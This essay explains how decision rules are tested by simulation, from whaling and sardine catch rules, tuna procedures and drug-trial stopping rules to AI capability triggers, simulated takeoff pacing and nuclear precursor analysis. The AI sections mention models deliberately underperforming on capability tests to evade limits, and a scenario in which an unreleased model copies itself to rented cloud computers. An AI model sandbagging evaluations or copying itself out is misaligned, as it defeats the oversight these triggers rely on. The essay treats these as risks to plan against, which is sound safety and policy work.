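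The designers then tuned the rule by running the basic trial with slow-breeding whales many times and adjusting the percentile until the median population after 100 years was 60, 66 or 72 per cent of carrying capacity. The choice among these targets was a matter of policy and depended on how cautious the designers wanted to be. Flu analysts calibrate in a similar way, but they use past winters instead of simulated centuries.

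Aldrin and colleagues extended the simulations to 300 years and found that the whale population was still increasing at year 100. By year 300, it had reached 73, 74 and 76 per cent under the three settings. Two settings that were twelve points apart on the usual measure were only three points apart at year 300, because whales breed too slowly for a century to show the full effect of a rule.

The International Whaling Commission adopted the procedure in 1994 but did not use it. Under *Resolution 1994-5* (1994), members first had to agree on all the other rules for supervising whaling. Six years later, the commission still lacked three of these, including a system of inspection. Goodman (2017), in *Evolution of the IWC Scientific Committee*, blames a deep split between members who accept managed whaling and members who oppose all whaling. Goodman works for a Japanese whaling research institute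 and is not a neutral observer, but members did not reach agreement later either. At the commission's 67th meeting, they did not adopt a proposal to set catch limits for certain species, according to its *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention*.

Two countries have used the algorithm on their own. Norway uses it to set its minke whale catch. Japan left the whaling convention in June 2019 and used the algorithm to calculate limits for three species before resuming commercial whaling the next month, according to *Catch limits for western North Pacific sei, Bryde's and common minke whales* by Japan's RMP Team. Japan chose the 60 per cent setting, the least cautious of the usual three.

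Simulation gave the scientists a rule they could agree on without any record of its use. It could not settle whether to hunt whales at all, and members who wanted no whaling had no reason to care whether the target was 60 or 72 per cent. The target covers 100 years from 1994, so nobody will be able to check it against real whales until 2094.

### When tested rules met the sea

The 1998 sardine rule also came out of simulations, in which the stock's growth depended on the environment. The rule used the three-year average temperature at Scripps Pier in La Jolla, California, as its environmental measure. In later years, the water at the pier no longer followed the same trend as the ocean offshore. A 2013 workshop found that the sardines' breeding success was most closely related to temperatures from an offshore survey. Analysts rebuilt the operating models and tested new candidates, and managers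 revised the rule in 2014.

The analysts had been right that temperature mattered, but their simulations assumed that readings at the pier would remain a good guide to it, and only new data could show otherwise. The trigger came into use soon afterwards, in 2015, when the Pacific Fishery Management Council closed the main sardine fishery because the estimated stock had fallen below 150,000 tonnes.

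Several countries catch southern bluefin tuna, a valuable fish. Their joint commission could not agree on a total catch for almost a decade, because scientists disagreed about the state of the stock. Kurota, Hiramatsu and colleagues (2010), in *Developing a management procedure robust to uncertainty for southern bluefin tuna*, describe how the commission began work in 2002 on a rule that would adjust the catch as new data came in. The countries could agree on such a rule even if they still disagreed about the state of the stock.

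The developers then discovered that the tuna fleets had caught more in the past than the official figures showed, which none of their trials had allowed for. A wrong catch history affects everything that analysts fit to it, including the estimate of how productive the fish are. The scientists also found from an updated assessment that the stock had moved outside the range their operating models predicted. They revised the models before the final tests.

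In 2011 the commission adopted a rule meant to give the stock a 70 per cent probability of recovering to 20 per cent of its unfished size by 2035. The commission's own 2020 assessment put the stock at about 20 per cent already. This is a good result, but a single recovery is little evidence of whether 70 per cent was the right figure. Punt and colleagues note that such a figure depends on which models the analysts include and how they weight them. They consider the middle of the range of results fairly dependable, but not the ends.

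### Clauses for the unexpected

After the tuna experience, Punt and colleagues think early enthusiasts were probably mistaken to hope that managers could leave a tested rule to run on autopilot. They recommend that every rule have a timetable for reviews and an "exceptional circumstances" clause stating when managers may override it.

*Some Lessons from Implementing Management Procedures* (Butterworth, 2008) explains that the clause lets managers override the rule only if there is compelling evidence that the stock has moved outside the range of conditions in the trials. They therefore have to keep assessing the stock, usually every year, even though the rule no longer needs the assessment to set the catch. If the clause applies, they can adjust the catch by hand and bring the next review forward. For fish whose numbers rise and fall quickly, such as sardine and anchovy, South African scientists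 have written the emergency response in advance and tested it by simulation too.

Butterworth sees a danger in the clause because a fixed rule is meant to stop people from adjusting the catch each year to suit themselves, and any exception gives them a chance to do so. The requirement for compelling evidence is meant to limit that chance.

South African managers have had to use these clauses more often than the simulations predicted. This does not surprise Butterworth, because analysts usually base the range of simulated conditions on how the fish have behaved in the past, and the fish may behave differently in the future. Butterworth opposes solving this by testing against a much wider range, because a rule that works under almost any conditions will allow smaller catches, and the fishing industry would object that the wider range was arbitrary. Butterworth prefers a rule that everyone accepts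 and that occasionally needs to be overridden.

That trade-off makes sense for anchovy, because managers can notice the surprise and override the rule the next year, but not for a danger that does irreversible harm the first time it falls outside the tested range. The frequency of overrides in South Africa is the best available evidence of how far to trust the edges of such a range, even when experts have decades of data.

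Under the whaling commission's procedure, the catch limit falls in steps to zero if no new survey arrives within a set period. Whalers therefore cannot gain by neglecting to count whales. More precise surveys also allow larger catches.

The whaling commission reviews its procedures every five years, South Africa planned to do so every four, and the tuna commission every nine. In its 2007 review of the bowhead rule, the whaling commission considered evidence that the whales might belong to two separate stocks instead of one. The scientists added this possibility to the simulations, found that the rule still performed well, and left it unchanged.

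### "Ignorance disguised as mathematics?"

Rochet and Rice (2009), two fishery scientists who considered the method a real advance, wrote its best-known criticism, *Simulation-based management strategy evaluation: ignorance disguised as mathematics?* They argued that analysts who do not know a value often replace it with a distribution of possible values, and that this requires more knowledge, because they must then know the distribution's shape as well as its center.

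They also objected to combining results from different models. Suppose a stock has a 1 per cent chance of collapse under one theory of its breeding and a 39 per cent chance under another. An analyst who weights the theories equally will report 20 per cent, which is wrong whichever theory is true.

Rochet and Rice's most serious objection concerns rare events. Managers mainly want to know the chance of a disaster, which lies in the tail of the distribution, where there are few or no observations. Rochet and Rice took yearly estimates for four real fish stocks, fitted three standard curves to each, and used each curve to calculate the chance of the stock being below a danger level.

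| Stock | Normal curve | Lognormal curve | Gamma curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltic sprat | 7.3% | 1.7% | 2.4% |
| Icelandic saithe | 12.3% | 6.0% | 9.5% |
| Blue whiting | 17.7% | 12.8% | 16.6% |
| Irish Sea plaice | 8.7% | 4.0% | 5.9% |

Rochet and Rice wrote that the curves fit the data almost equally well. This is true for sprat, where the data are only twice as probable under the lognormal curve as under the normal, though the lognormal gives a quarter of the risk. But by the same measure, which they also report, the lognormal curve fits better by a factor of about 37 for plaice and over 2,000 for saithe. These factors overstate the evidence because stock sizes in neighbouring years are similar, but a careful analyst would probably still drop the normal curve for those two stocks. The risks from the two remaining curves then differ by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6, which most managers could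 accept.

But all these risks are above 1 per cent, and the curves come from a few decades of data on stocks that had sometimes been low. For rarer events, the data would distinguish the curves even less well, and the curves' answers would differ more. Punt and colleagues, who defend the method, make the same point when they advise against standards such as a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of overfishing. A trigger for catastrophic harm may have to fire at a probability that low. The more the harm of a missed warning exceeds that of a false alarm, the lower the right threshold, and simulation is least accurate at very low probabilities.

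Butterworth, Bentley and colleagues (2010), in *Purported flaws in management strategy evaluation*, replied that the difficulty with rare events was already well known. They also rejected Rochet and Rice's claim that resampling the existing data at random makes low values look rarer than they are. They are right, because each observation is equally likely to be selected, so low values turn up, on average, as often as they do in the data. But resampling can never produce a value lower than the lowest one on record, so it does not help with a disaster that has not happened yet.

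Their main answer was that analysts use the method to compare rules and rarely need the absolute level of risk. Errors in the operating model tend to affect all the candidate rules. If one rule leads to fewer collapses than another in every version of the simulated sea, it is probably safer in the real sea, even if all the risk percentages are wrong.

Ranking the rules correctly is enough when one rule is better in every respect, but managers usually have to choose between a safer rule and one that allows a larger catch. Suppose one rule gives 100,000 tonnes a year and a second gives 80,000 with fewer collapses. Whether the extra safety is worth 20,000 tonnes a year depends on whether the chance of collapse falls from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent or from 0.02 per cent to 0.005 per cent. The simulation therefore has to get the size of the difference right as well as the order.

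Simulation can even rank the rules in the wrong order. Many analysts save time by adding random error to the true stock in the simulation instead of simulating the full stock assessment. When European scientists tried both methods on the same set of rules, a different rule came out best under each. They later reviewed 18 European evaluations and found that only 4 had simulated the actual assessment. The sardine analysts also took the shortcut because managers needed an answer in time, but they first used simulation to estimate how large the errors should be.

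The two sides also disagreed about when people should use judgement. Rochet and Rice feared that analysts would favour rules simple enough to simulate, and that such rules would leave no room for intelligent people to respond to what they see. Butterworth and colleagues wanted people to use their judgement in the reviews every few years, because those who adjust the catch every year are likely to be reacting to noise in the data.

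Rochet and Rice accepted that simulation is good at finding bad rules. The real sea is more complicated than any model of it, so a rule that fails throughout the simulations will almost certainly fail in practice. They doubted that simulation could pick the best of several reasonable rules, and Butterworth and colleagues' reply does not remove that doubt when the rules differ mainly in how they perform in rare events.

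Two of their suggestions would help anyone judging a simulated result. They asked analysts to report how many of the model's values came from data on the actual stock, how many came from the literature, and how many were guesses. They also wanted more comparisons of rules with what happened afterwards, as the Bristol Bay managers do when they work out when the old salmon rule would have opened the fishery. Analysts can follow the first suggestion before a rule has ever fired, but the second is useful only once the rule has a history.

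### Stopping rules in drug trials

Drug companies also test a rule by simulation before its only use. In many clinical trials, a committee looks at the results several times and can stop the trial early if the drug is clearly working. The designers decide in advance how strong the evidence must be at each look, which makes the stopping rule a trigger. If the drug does nothing, a single test at the usual 5 per cent level has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. Testing at that level at each of five evenly spaced looks raises the chance to about 14 per cent. Requiring a level of about 1.6 per cent at each look brings it back to 5 per cent.

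Statisticians can calculate these figures directly for simple trials. The designers of an adaptive trial may also plan to enlarge it, drop a dose or assign more patients to the better-performing treatment, depending on early results. Such a plan often has no formula for its error rate, so the designers simulate thousands of trials of a useless drug and count how often the plan declares success. With 10,000 simulated trials, chance usually shifts an estimate of 5 per cent by less than half a percentage point.

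In *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019), the US Food and Drug Administration expects companies to write down the rules for adapting a trial before it starts, show that they have limited the chance of a false conclusion, and keep the interim results from the people running the trial. If a company relies on simulation, the agency wants to see which scenarios it simulated, why those are enough, and how many times it ran each one.

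The agency has good reason to trust these simulations more than a fishery manager can trust a simulation of a fishery. Doctors assign patients to the drug or the placebo at random, so if the drug does nothing, the two groups differ only by chance, and the designers know how that chance behaves because they set up the randomization. They still have to try different values for what they do not control, such as how many patients drop out or how often untreated patients recover. The chance of missing a drug that works is much harder to estimate, because it depends on the size of the drug's effect, which nobody knows before the trial.

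## Simulating AI capability triggers

Analysts can test an AI capability trigger with the same kind of simulation used to test a fishery's catch rule. They would simulate many possible futures of AI development, apply the trigger in each, and count how often the safeguards arrive in time. Each part of a fishery simulation has a counterpart in the AI simulation.

| Part of the simulation | Sardine fishery | AI capability trigger |
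|---|---|---|
| Operating model | How the stock breeds, grows and dies | How fast the ability of AI models grows |
| Observation | Surveys with errors | Evaluations that may hide part of a model's ability |
| Rule | The catch formula and its 150,000-tonne cut-off | The capability threshold and the test schedule |
| Implementation | Fleets that exceed their limit | The months that safeguards take, and whether the developer builds them |
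| Performance | The catch, and how often the stock falls too low | Months of danger without safeguards, and months of safeguards without danger |

Unlike catches, which change the number of fish, safeguards such as classifiers do not slow the growth of AI ability. Analysts can therefore simulate a trigger for safeguards by comparing how fast ability rises with how fast people build the safeguards. If the trigger pauses or limits research, it slows the growth itself, and the simulation needs the full feedback loop.

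### A trigger worked by hand

This example uses invented figures. Let r be the number of times a model's ability doubles each month, on whatever scale the developer uses. Safeguards take L = 6 months to build, and the developer tests every D = 3 months. Because of under-elicitation, a model always tests u = 1 doubling below its true ability. The safety buffer is also measured in doublings.

In the worst case, a model tests just below the threshold and the developer does nothing. By the next test, three months later, ability has risen by rD, and the trigger fires. The developer then builds safeguards for six months while ability rises by another rL. All this time the true ability has been u higher than the tests showed. The safeguards will be ready in time only if the buffer covers all three amounts:

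buffer = r(L + D) + u

If ability doubles every four months, r is 0.25 and the buffer is 0.25 × 9 + 1 = 3.25 doublings. If it doubles every two months, the buffer is 5.5 doublings. The developer has to choose a buffer before knowing which pace is right, so it is useful to test each buffer at both paces.

| | Ability doubles every 4 months | Ability doubles every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer of 3.25 | Safeguards ready 0 to 3 months early | Safeguards ready 1.5 to 4.5 months late |
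| Buffer of 5.5 | Safeguards ready 9 to 12 months early | Safeguards ready 0 to 3 months early |

With the smaller buffer and the faster pace, true ability is already one doubling above the threshold by the time a test could first show that the threshold has been reached. That leaves 2.25 doublings before the danger, or 4.5 months at one doubling every two months. The next scheduled test comes up to three months after a test could first show this, and the safeguards arrive six months after the test, so they are late even if the test happens on the first day.

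The pause that an if-then commitment requires would not help here if it depends on the same tests. The first test after the firing comes three months later, when the model still scores below the dangerous level, and the next comes at six months, on the day the safeguards are ready. The developer would see no reason to pause during the months when the model was dangerous and lacked safeguards.

### Choosing a buffer for an unknown pace

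The larger buffer is safe at both paces, but the developer may pay for idle safeguards for up to a year. Whether it is worthwhile depends on the probability of the faster pace and on how bad a late month is compared with an idle one. The comparison below assumes that test dates fall at random, so that the ranges in the table average out at their midpoints. If a late month is 10 times as bad as an idle month, the larger buffer is the better choice when the faster pace has a probability above 24 per cent. This threshold falls to 2.9 per cent if a late month is 100 times as bad, and to 0.3 per cent if it is 1,000 times as bad. For a catastrophic risk, a developer should therefore set the buffer for the fastest pace it cannot rule out, even if it considers that pace unlikely.

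A developer can also make the unknown pace matter less by building the safeguards in advance. The two buffers differ by 2.25 doublings because the faster pace produces that many more doublings over the nine months of delay. If the safeguards are already built and take only one month to switch on, the buffers become 2 and 3 doublings, a gap of one. More frequent testing helps less. With monthly tests and a six-month build, the buffer for the faster pace falls only from 5.5 to 4.5 doublings.

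Anthropic's first policy used a sixfold margin of scale, which is about 2.6 doublings. With the invented delays above, that margin would be enough if scale doubled no faster than every 5.7 months. The computing power used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, so the margin would have left almost no room for gains from better algorithms.

Another approach is to adjust the buffer to the measured pace of progress. One company's policy allows it to test more often or move its alert threshold if "the rate of progress suggests our safety buffer is no longer adequate". Stelling and colleagues scored the policy 10 per cent on testing frequency because it did not give the buffer's size or explain how the company would decide how often to test. They also objected to running new tests only after someone notices a jump in ability, since the jump might already be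 too large for the safeguards.

Measuring the pace works only if it stays steady, and the available operating models differ on whether it will. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) links the length of the tasks that AI models can complete to the growth of computing power, so if that growth halves, task length also grows half as fast. This simple theory rules out an acceleration driven by software alone, which other modellers consider the main danger.

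*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) simulates such an acceleration. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, took the main figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The simulated "takeoff" starts when AI fully automates software engineering and ends 18 months later, when AI outperforms top human experts at nearly all intellectual tasks. Better AI speeds up the research that produces its successor, so the first half of the capability gain takes 15.1 months and the second half takes under three.

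In that world, a developer that places its threshold three-quarters of the way along has one month left when the model reaches it. By Gan's equations, a developer that needs nine months for testing and building must fire the trigger when ability has covered 18 per cent of the distance. Extrapolating the pace at that moment would predict a further 28 per cent over the next nine months, but the simulated AI covers 82 per cent.

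Small changes to an operating model can also shift its dates substantially. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) adapted the AI Futures Project's simulation by assuming that AI improves only slowly at judging whether a research result will hold up in real use, which moved the end of the takeoff from June 2027 to February 2029. A rule that works at only one of those dates is too fragile to adopt.

### Pacing rules in a simulated takeoff

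Of the work described here, Gan's paper comes closest to testing rules as fishery scientists do. It compares several ways of slowing a leading AI company, most of them from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). One sets minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research, which leaves less for improving the AI. Another lets the company use only older models in its research. A third is a year-long pause, with the freed computing power moved to safety research. A fourth caps the monthly chance of an irreversible loss of control. When the chance reaches the cap, the company slows down just enough to keep it there.

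In the simulation, keeping a powerful model in use carries a risk of catastrophe every month, and training a stronger one carries a risk each time. Safety research reduces both risks, but nobody knows by how much. Gan therefore reran the rules under ten versions of the safety technology, adjusting each rule to use the same amount of delay. Without any rule, the chance of catastrophe was 75 per cent in every version.

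| Rule | Change in the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety research | 15 to 71 lower |
| Pause with computing power moved to safety research | 21 to 68 lower |
| Older models only in research | From 12 higher to 36 lower |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | From 24 higher to 74 lower |

The ceiling has both the best and the worst result in the table. It delays development late in the takeoff, when the models in use are most dangerous, so the extra months are harmful if safety research achieves little in them. The pause has the best worst case, but a planner who trusted a single version of the technology might well choose the ceiling.

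If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the danger. The minimum shares then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points and the restriction to older models raises it by 16.8, because the world spends more time with each risky model. A year-long pause at the start still lowers the chance by 4.7 points, because computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the company later passes through the dangerous stages faster. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the chance.

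The window for acting can also be narrow. In one version, safety research becomes more productive as AI improves, and old results lose some of their value. Gan found that a year-long pause kept the monthly risk below about 15 per cent only if it started between months 13.5 and 15.8. Earlier pauses produced too little research of lasting value, and later ones started after the risk had already passed the limit. A company that tested every three months could miss this 2.3-month window. In the hand-worked example, firing the trigger earlier costs money but is never less safe. That holds for safeguards that take a fixed time to build, but not necessarily for a pause whose value depends on what researchers learn during it.

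The ceiling is fully a rule in the loop because it responds to the simulated danger and changes what happens next. The other rules run on fixed settings. All the rules have advantages that a real trigger would lack. The simulated regulator knows the monthly risk exactly, so the simulation has no equivalent of under-elicitation or the gap between tests, and the company always obeys.

Gan also models foreign competition only as a 12-month limit on delay. A related paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), adds a rival that keeps racing. If the rival is ignored, the ceiling lowers the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent, and the restriction to older models lowers it to 68. Both rules fail with the rival included, because they slow the leader late in the takeoff and let an unrestrained rival catch up at the highest ability. A better policy leaves 5 per cent of computing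 power for improving the AI and gives 25 per cent to safety research. The global chance of catastrophe is then 41 per cent, about three-quarters of it from the rival.

### Modelling a delay

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for legislation and describes voluntary steps by the company. Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks. Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new, significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and Anthropic committed to trying a 14-day version.

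The AI Futures Project ran its own simulation to estimate the effects. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because other research continues during the delay. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the takeoff, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60-to-90-day wait would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians of wide distributions.

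In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's simulation to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. During a wait, researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. The two analyses broadly agree, but they don't independently confirm each other because they share an operating model.

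The six-week delay is a single event, so the simulation of it contains no rule. The waiting period is a rule, and the simulated company follows it with each new model. Amodei's version applies only to models with significantly greater capabilities, but Lifland generously assumed that it would cover every small improvement. The simulation therefore leaves out the test that decides whether the waiting period applies to a model, which is what makes the proposal a capability trigger. Under Amodei's version, a company could release a series of small improvements, none significant on its own, and never have to wait.

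Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that limiting research on AI capabilities to 15 per cent of a company's computing power from January 2027 would delay the takeoff by a year. Because the limit starts on a fixed date, it needs no capability test. The AI Futures Project's August proposal recommends that governments measure AI capabilities and adjust the limits accordingly. In its simulation, however, the limits begin when companies fully automate software engineering and then stay fixed. The simulation therefore assumes that somebody recognises this milestone immediately.

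A "freeze" would be a capability trigger in the ordinary sense, because it would bar companies from using any model above a chosen level of ability for AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judged a limit on computing power to be about as good as a freeze or slightly better, because the limit slows research immediately. They would prefer to combine the two. To test a freeze as a trigger, analysts would also need to simulate companies misjudging which models are above the level.

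### Scenarios and role play

Planners can also test whether anyone could carry out the action that a trigger requires. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) did this for governments. It built a library of AI crisis scenarios covering loss of control, concentration of power, biological weapons and cyberattacks. To avoid picking only the scenarios they found likely, the researchers varied three yes-or-no features within each type of crisis, such as whether someone intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit each combination.

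They then asked which government abilities each crisis would require. They rated an ability on whether a competent government could use it in time without preparation, whether anything could replace it, and how much it would help. They had rated only 13 of the 65 abilities, at most twice each, and describe the results as illustrative.

All but one of the 13 abilities would need preparation before the crisis. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of them at once, so lacking even one could ruin the response. The rankings hardly changed with the government's strategy. Coordination ranked near the top under most strategies, while the ability to contain an AI system already in use ranked at the top only when Mengesha and colleagues counted abilities that would stop the crisis. If a fuller study also finds stable rankings, a government could start preparing without first agreeing on how likely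 each crisis is.

Mengesha and colleagues did not test a trigger rule. They state that their method does not specify triggers, which they call "a deliberate non-goal, and a real limit". Their ratings concern L in the hand-worked example. A government that starts from nothing needs a much larger buffer than one that has already decided who will act and under what legal powers.

In a tabletop exercise, people play a company's managers, a regulator or a rival, and a facilitator tells them what happens next. Mengesha and colleagues describe a suitable opening scenario, in which an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers. The players have to work out who would notice, which agency would be responsible, and what powers it would need to shut the model down.

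Such an exercise tests a trigger only if the players have the written policy in front of them and the facilitator gives them test results with realistic errors. If the players see a model score just under the threshold, with a major release due in two weeks and a rumour that a rival is ahead, their arguments would quickly show whether the policy's wording settles the matter and who has the authority to decide. It would be much harder to learn how often a real company would obey the trigger, because the players lose no revenue by stopping. The sample is also small, so even if ten groups all obeyed, a refusal rate of up to 26 per cent would still be plausible.

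### Inputs that no data can supply

Developers can measure some of the quantities in the buffer formula. They know how often they test and can record how long safeguards took to build. They can estimate how much capability their tests miss by giving a second team more time with the same model. They can also measure how quickly capabilities grew across past models, although that pace may change.

The link from capability to harm is different, because nobody has observed the harm. Gan's 75 per cent chance of harm comes from the AI Futures Project, which offered it "for the sake of example". Gan then chose the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause would cut the chance to 40 per cent, another figure from the same example. These two illustrative figures, rather than any measurement, imply that each month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3 per cent of the later danger.

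*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which also builds on the AI Futures Project's figures, labels its inputs as assumed, imposed or fitted. The fitted values are not fitted to observations. One, for example, is set so that the simulated companies choose to spend half their computing power on improving AI, a share that is itself imposed. Rochet and Rice asked fishery analysts for this kind of labelling, which lets readers see that the simulated percentages cannot be estimates of real risk.

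Uncertainty about the level of danger does not always change the choice of rule. In Gan's simulations in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), moving computing power from customers to safety research early in the takeoff lowered the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent when the initial danger was lower. Both results were within one percentage point of the best rule tested that also cut capabilities research. This supports the fishery scientists' argument that simulations compare rules better than they measure risk. But the comparison held because Gan changed only the level of danger. In the ten versions of safety technology, the same ceiling could be much better or much worse than no rule.

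Deliberate attempts to evade a trigger are harder to simulate than the chance errors in a fish survey. The AI Futures Project warns that companies might make their models deliberately underperform on tests to avoid stricter limits. It thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the models further on the tested tasks and by having AI systems review the company's research. If auditors missed it, u would grow just when the trigger mattered most. In the hand-worked example, hiding two doublings instead of one would make the trigger fire up to two months late at the faster pace, even with the 5.5 buffer.

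A criminal who wants help with a weapon will look for the least protected model and the easiest way around its safeguards, and may wait for a better opportunity. A simulation that gives each user a fixed, small chance of success leaves out these choices.

Analysts cannot use fishing fleets' record of exceeding catch limits to estimate how often AI developers would comply with a trigger, because the incentives are different. Mengesha and colleagues note that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, makes any slowdown depend on verifiable measures by rivals. To simulate that commitment, analysts would have to predict how several companies would respond to one another. The AI Futures Project also expects companies to pressure the outside assessors who would judge their risk, and thinks it would be hard to build an institution that can resist. Analysts can simulate different rates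 of noncompliance to find where a rule stops working, but they have no record from which to estimate the actual rate.

### Rejecting bad rules

A simulation can still show that a rule fails under conditions everyone accepts as possible. The hand-worked example does this for the buffer of 3.25. To reject that buffer, a critic only has to show that ability might double every two months, and the developer would then have to defend its claim that this cannot happen. As with catch rules, passing the test shows much less than failing it.

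A trigger can fail because of how it is worded. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anterola, Ball and colleagues write a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. A company crosses it when its models improve at five times the baseline pace and its latest two models are at least three months apart. They point out that a company that releases models more often than every three months can never cross it, however fast its models improve. Their corrected version compares the latest model with the most recent one that is at least three months older.

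Running the corrected version on invented figures shows a delay. Suppose a company releases a model every month and its pace of progress jumps to six times the baseline. After two months, the average pace over the last three months is only 4.3 times the baseline. The average crosses the threshold after three months, when the company has already made as much progress as it normally would in 18 months. Whether that is too late depends on how far away the danger was, but the rule's writers should know about the delay before they adopt it.

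Gan shows that no rule can keep certain promises together if safety research is too unproductive. For example, a regulator might promise both to keep the monthly risk under a ceiling and to delay no milestone by more than 12 months. In Gan's scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without safety research. Even if the company used all its computing power for safety research, it would need 17.2 months to reduce the danger enough, and the takeoff can last at most 30 months. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumed, no rule can keep both promises. The exact percentage depends on the invented scenario, but the argument does not. Anyone who makes both promises is also claiming that safety research has some minimum productivity, and can be asked for evidence of it.

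Analysts could test published company policies the same way if the policies contained enough numbers. To simulate a trigger, they need to know how far the threshold is from the dangerous level of capability, how often the company tests, how much its tests might miss, and how long its safeguards take to put in place. The policy that Stelling and colleagues marked down mentions a buffer without giving its size, so an analyst would have to guess the size, and the result would reflect that guess rather than the policy.

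## Near misses as data

Simulating a capability trigger requires a probability that the capability leads to catastrophe, and nobody has observed such a catastrophe. Nuclear regulators once had the same problem. Before 1979 no commercial power reactor had suffered serious core damage, in which the fuel overheats and melts, so the accident record gave no useful estimate of how often it would happen. Reactors did have many smaller failures that might have ended in a melted core if more had gone wrong. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has spent more than forty years using those failures to estimate the probability of core damage.

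### From a broken generator to a probability

The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme began in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. An accident precursor is an event that would have damaged a reactor's core if one or more other things had gone wrong. Analysts find precursors in the reports that operators must legally file whenever a plant departs from the basis of its licence or a safety function fails or deteriorates. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, considers compliance almost complete, because NRC inspectors work at every plant and the penalties are severe. Analysts searched about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors.

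The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the current procedure. Reviewers discard about 85 per cent of the reports at the start. They keep reports of a loss of outside power, a leak of cooling water, a failed safety system, a sudden shutdown with complications, or any other event that, in their experience, could have damaged the core. A sudden shutdown in which all the safety equipment works does not count. Analysts then estimate the chance that each remaining event would have led to core damage, and call the event a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million.

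They make that estimate with an event tree, a diagram that starts from something that has gone wrong and branches at each safeguard according to whether the safeguard works. Each branch has a probability. Multiplying the probabilities along a path that ends in core damage gives the chance of that path, and adding up the chances of all such paths gives the chance of core damage.

In an invented example, a nuclear plant loses grid power. It has two emergency generators, and each fails one time in 20. If both fail, the crew must restore power before the fuel overheats, and they fail to do so one time in ten. The chance of core damage after losing grid power is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00025. If one generator was already under repair, the chance is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, twenty times higher. To calculate this conditional probability of core damage, analysts give whatever went wrong a probability of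 one and keep the ordinary probabilities for everything else.

Something similar happened at the Catawba plant in South Carolina in 1996. A transformer shorted out during a storm and cut off outside power, and a faulty breaker kept one of the two emergency generators from supplying any for almost two and a half hours. The NRC estimated the chance of core damage at 0.002.

The multiplication assumes the generators fail independently. If one failure in ten had a cause that also stopped the other generator, such as bad fuel, the invented plant's 0.00025 would rise to about 0.0007. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) report in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* that the risk model of a single Swiss plant, Leibstadt, contains 350 groups of components that might fail together.

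An event can be a precursor even if nothing happened to the reactor. Suppose one of the invented plant's generators is broken for three months and nobody notices. If the grid supply fails once in 25 years, it has a 1 per cent chance of failing during those months. The broken generator raises the chance of core damage over the period by 0.01 × (0.005 − 0.00025), or about 0.00005. That is almost fifty times the NRC's threshold for a precursor. Six of the ten precursors in the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) involved emergency generators, and each of those faults had lasted at least three months.

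### Adding events into a frequency

Analysts estimate how often a core will melt by adding up the conditional probabilities of all the precursors and dividing by the number of reactor-years, where one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year.

Suppose a group of reactors has run for 100 reactor-years with five precursors, whose conditional probabilities of core damage are 0.001, 0.0001, 0.0001, 0.00001 and 0.00001. Dividing their sum, 0.00122, by 100 gives about 0.000012 per reactor-year, or one damaged core in 82,000 reactor-years. Without the precursors, an analyst would know only that no core melted in 100 reactor-years, which is compatible with a rate as high as 3 per cent per reactor-year. The precursors lower the estimate more than 2,000-fold, but all of that reduction depends on the event tree being right.

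The largest event supplies 82 per cent of the total. Without it, the estimate would fall to about 0.000002. The real record is almost as uneven, with two of the 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024 accounting for about 65 per cent of total risk. A frequency estimated from near misses therefore depends mainly on the analysis of the few worst ones.

An analyst can also count the same accident more than once in the sum. Suppose a plant has one backup generator. The grid supply fails λ times a year, the generator is broken for a fraction q of the time, and the crew fails to restore power with probability r. The true frequency of core damage is λqr. Over T years there will be about λT grid failures, and the analyst gives each a conditional probability qr of core damage, which adds up to λqrT. The analyst also scores the periods when the generator is broken, which total about qT years. The grid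 can be expected to fail λqT times during them, and a fraction r of those failures would damage the core, which adds another λqrT. The sum is twice what it should be, because the analyst has counted the same accident under both the grid failures and the generator outages. If an accident needs three things to go wrong together, the sum can be up to three times the true value.

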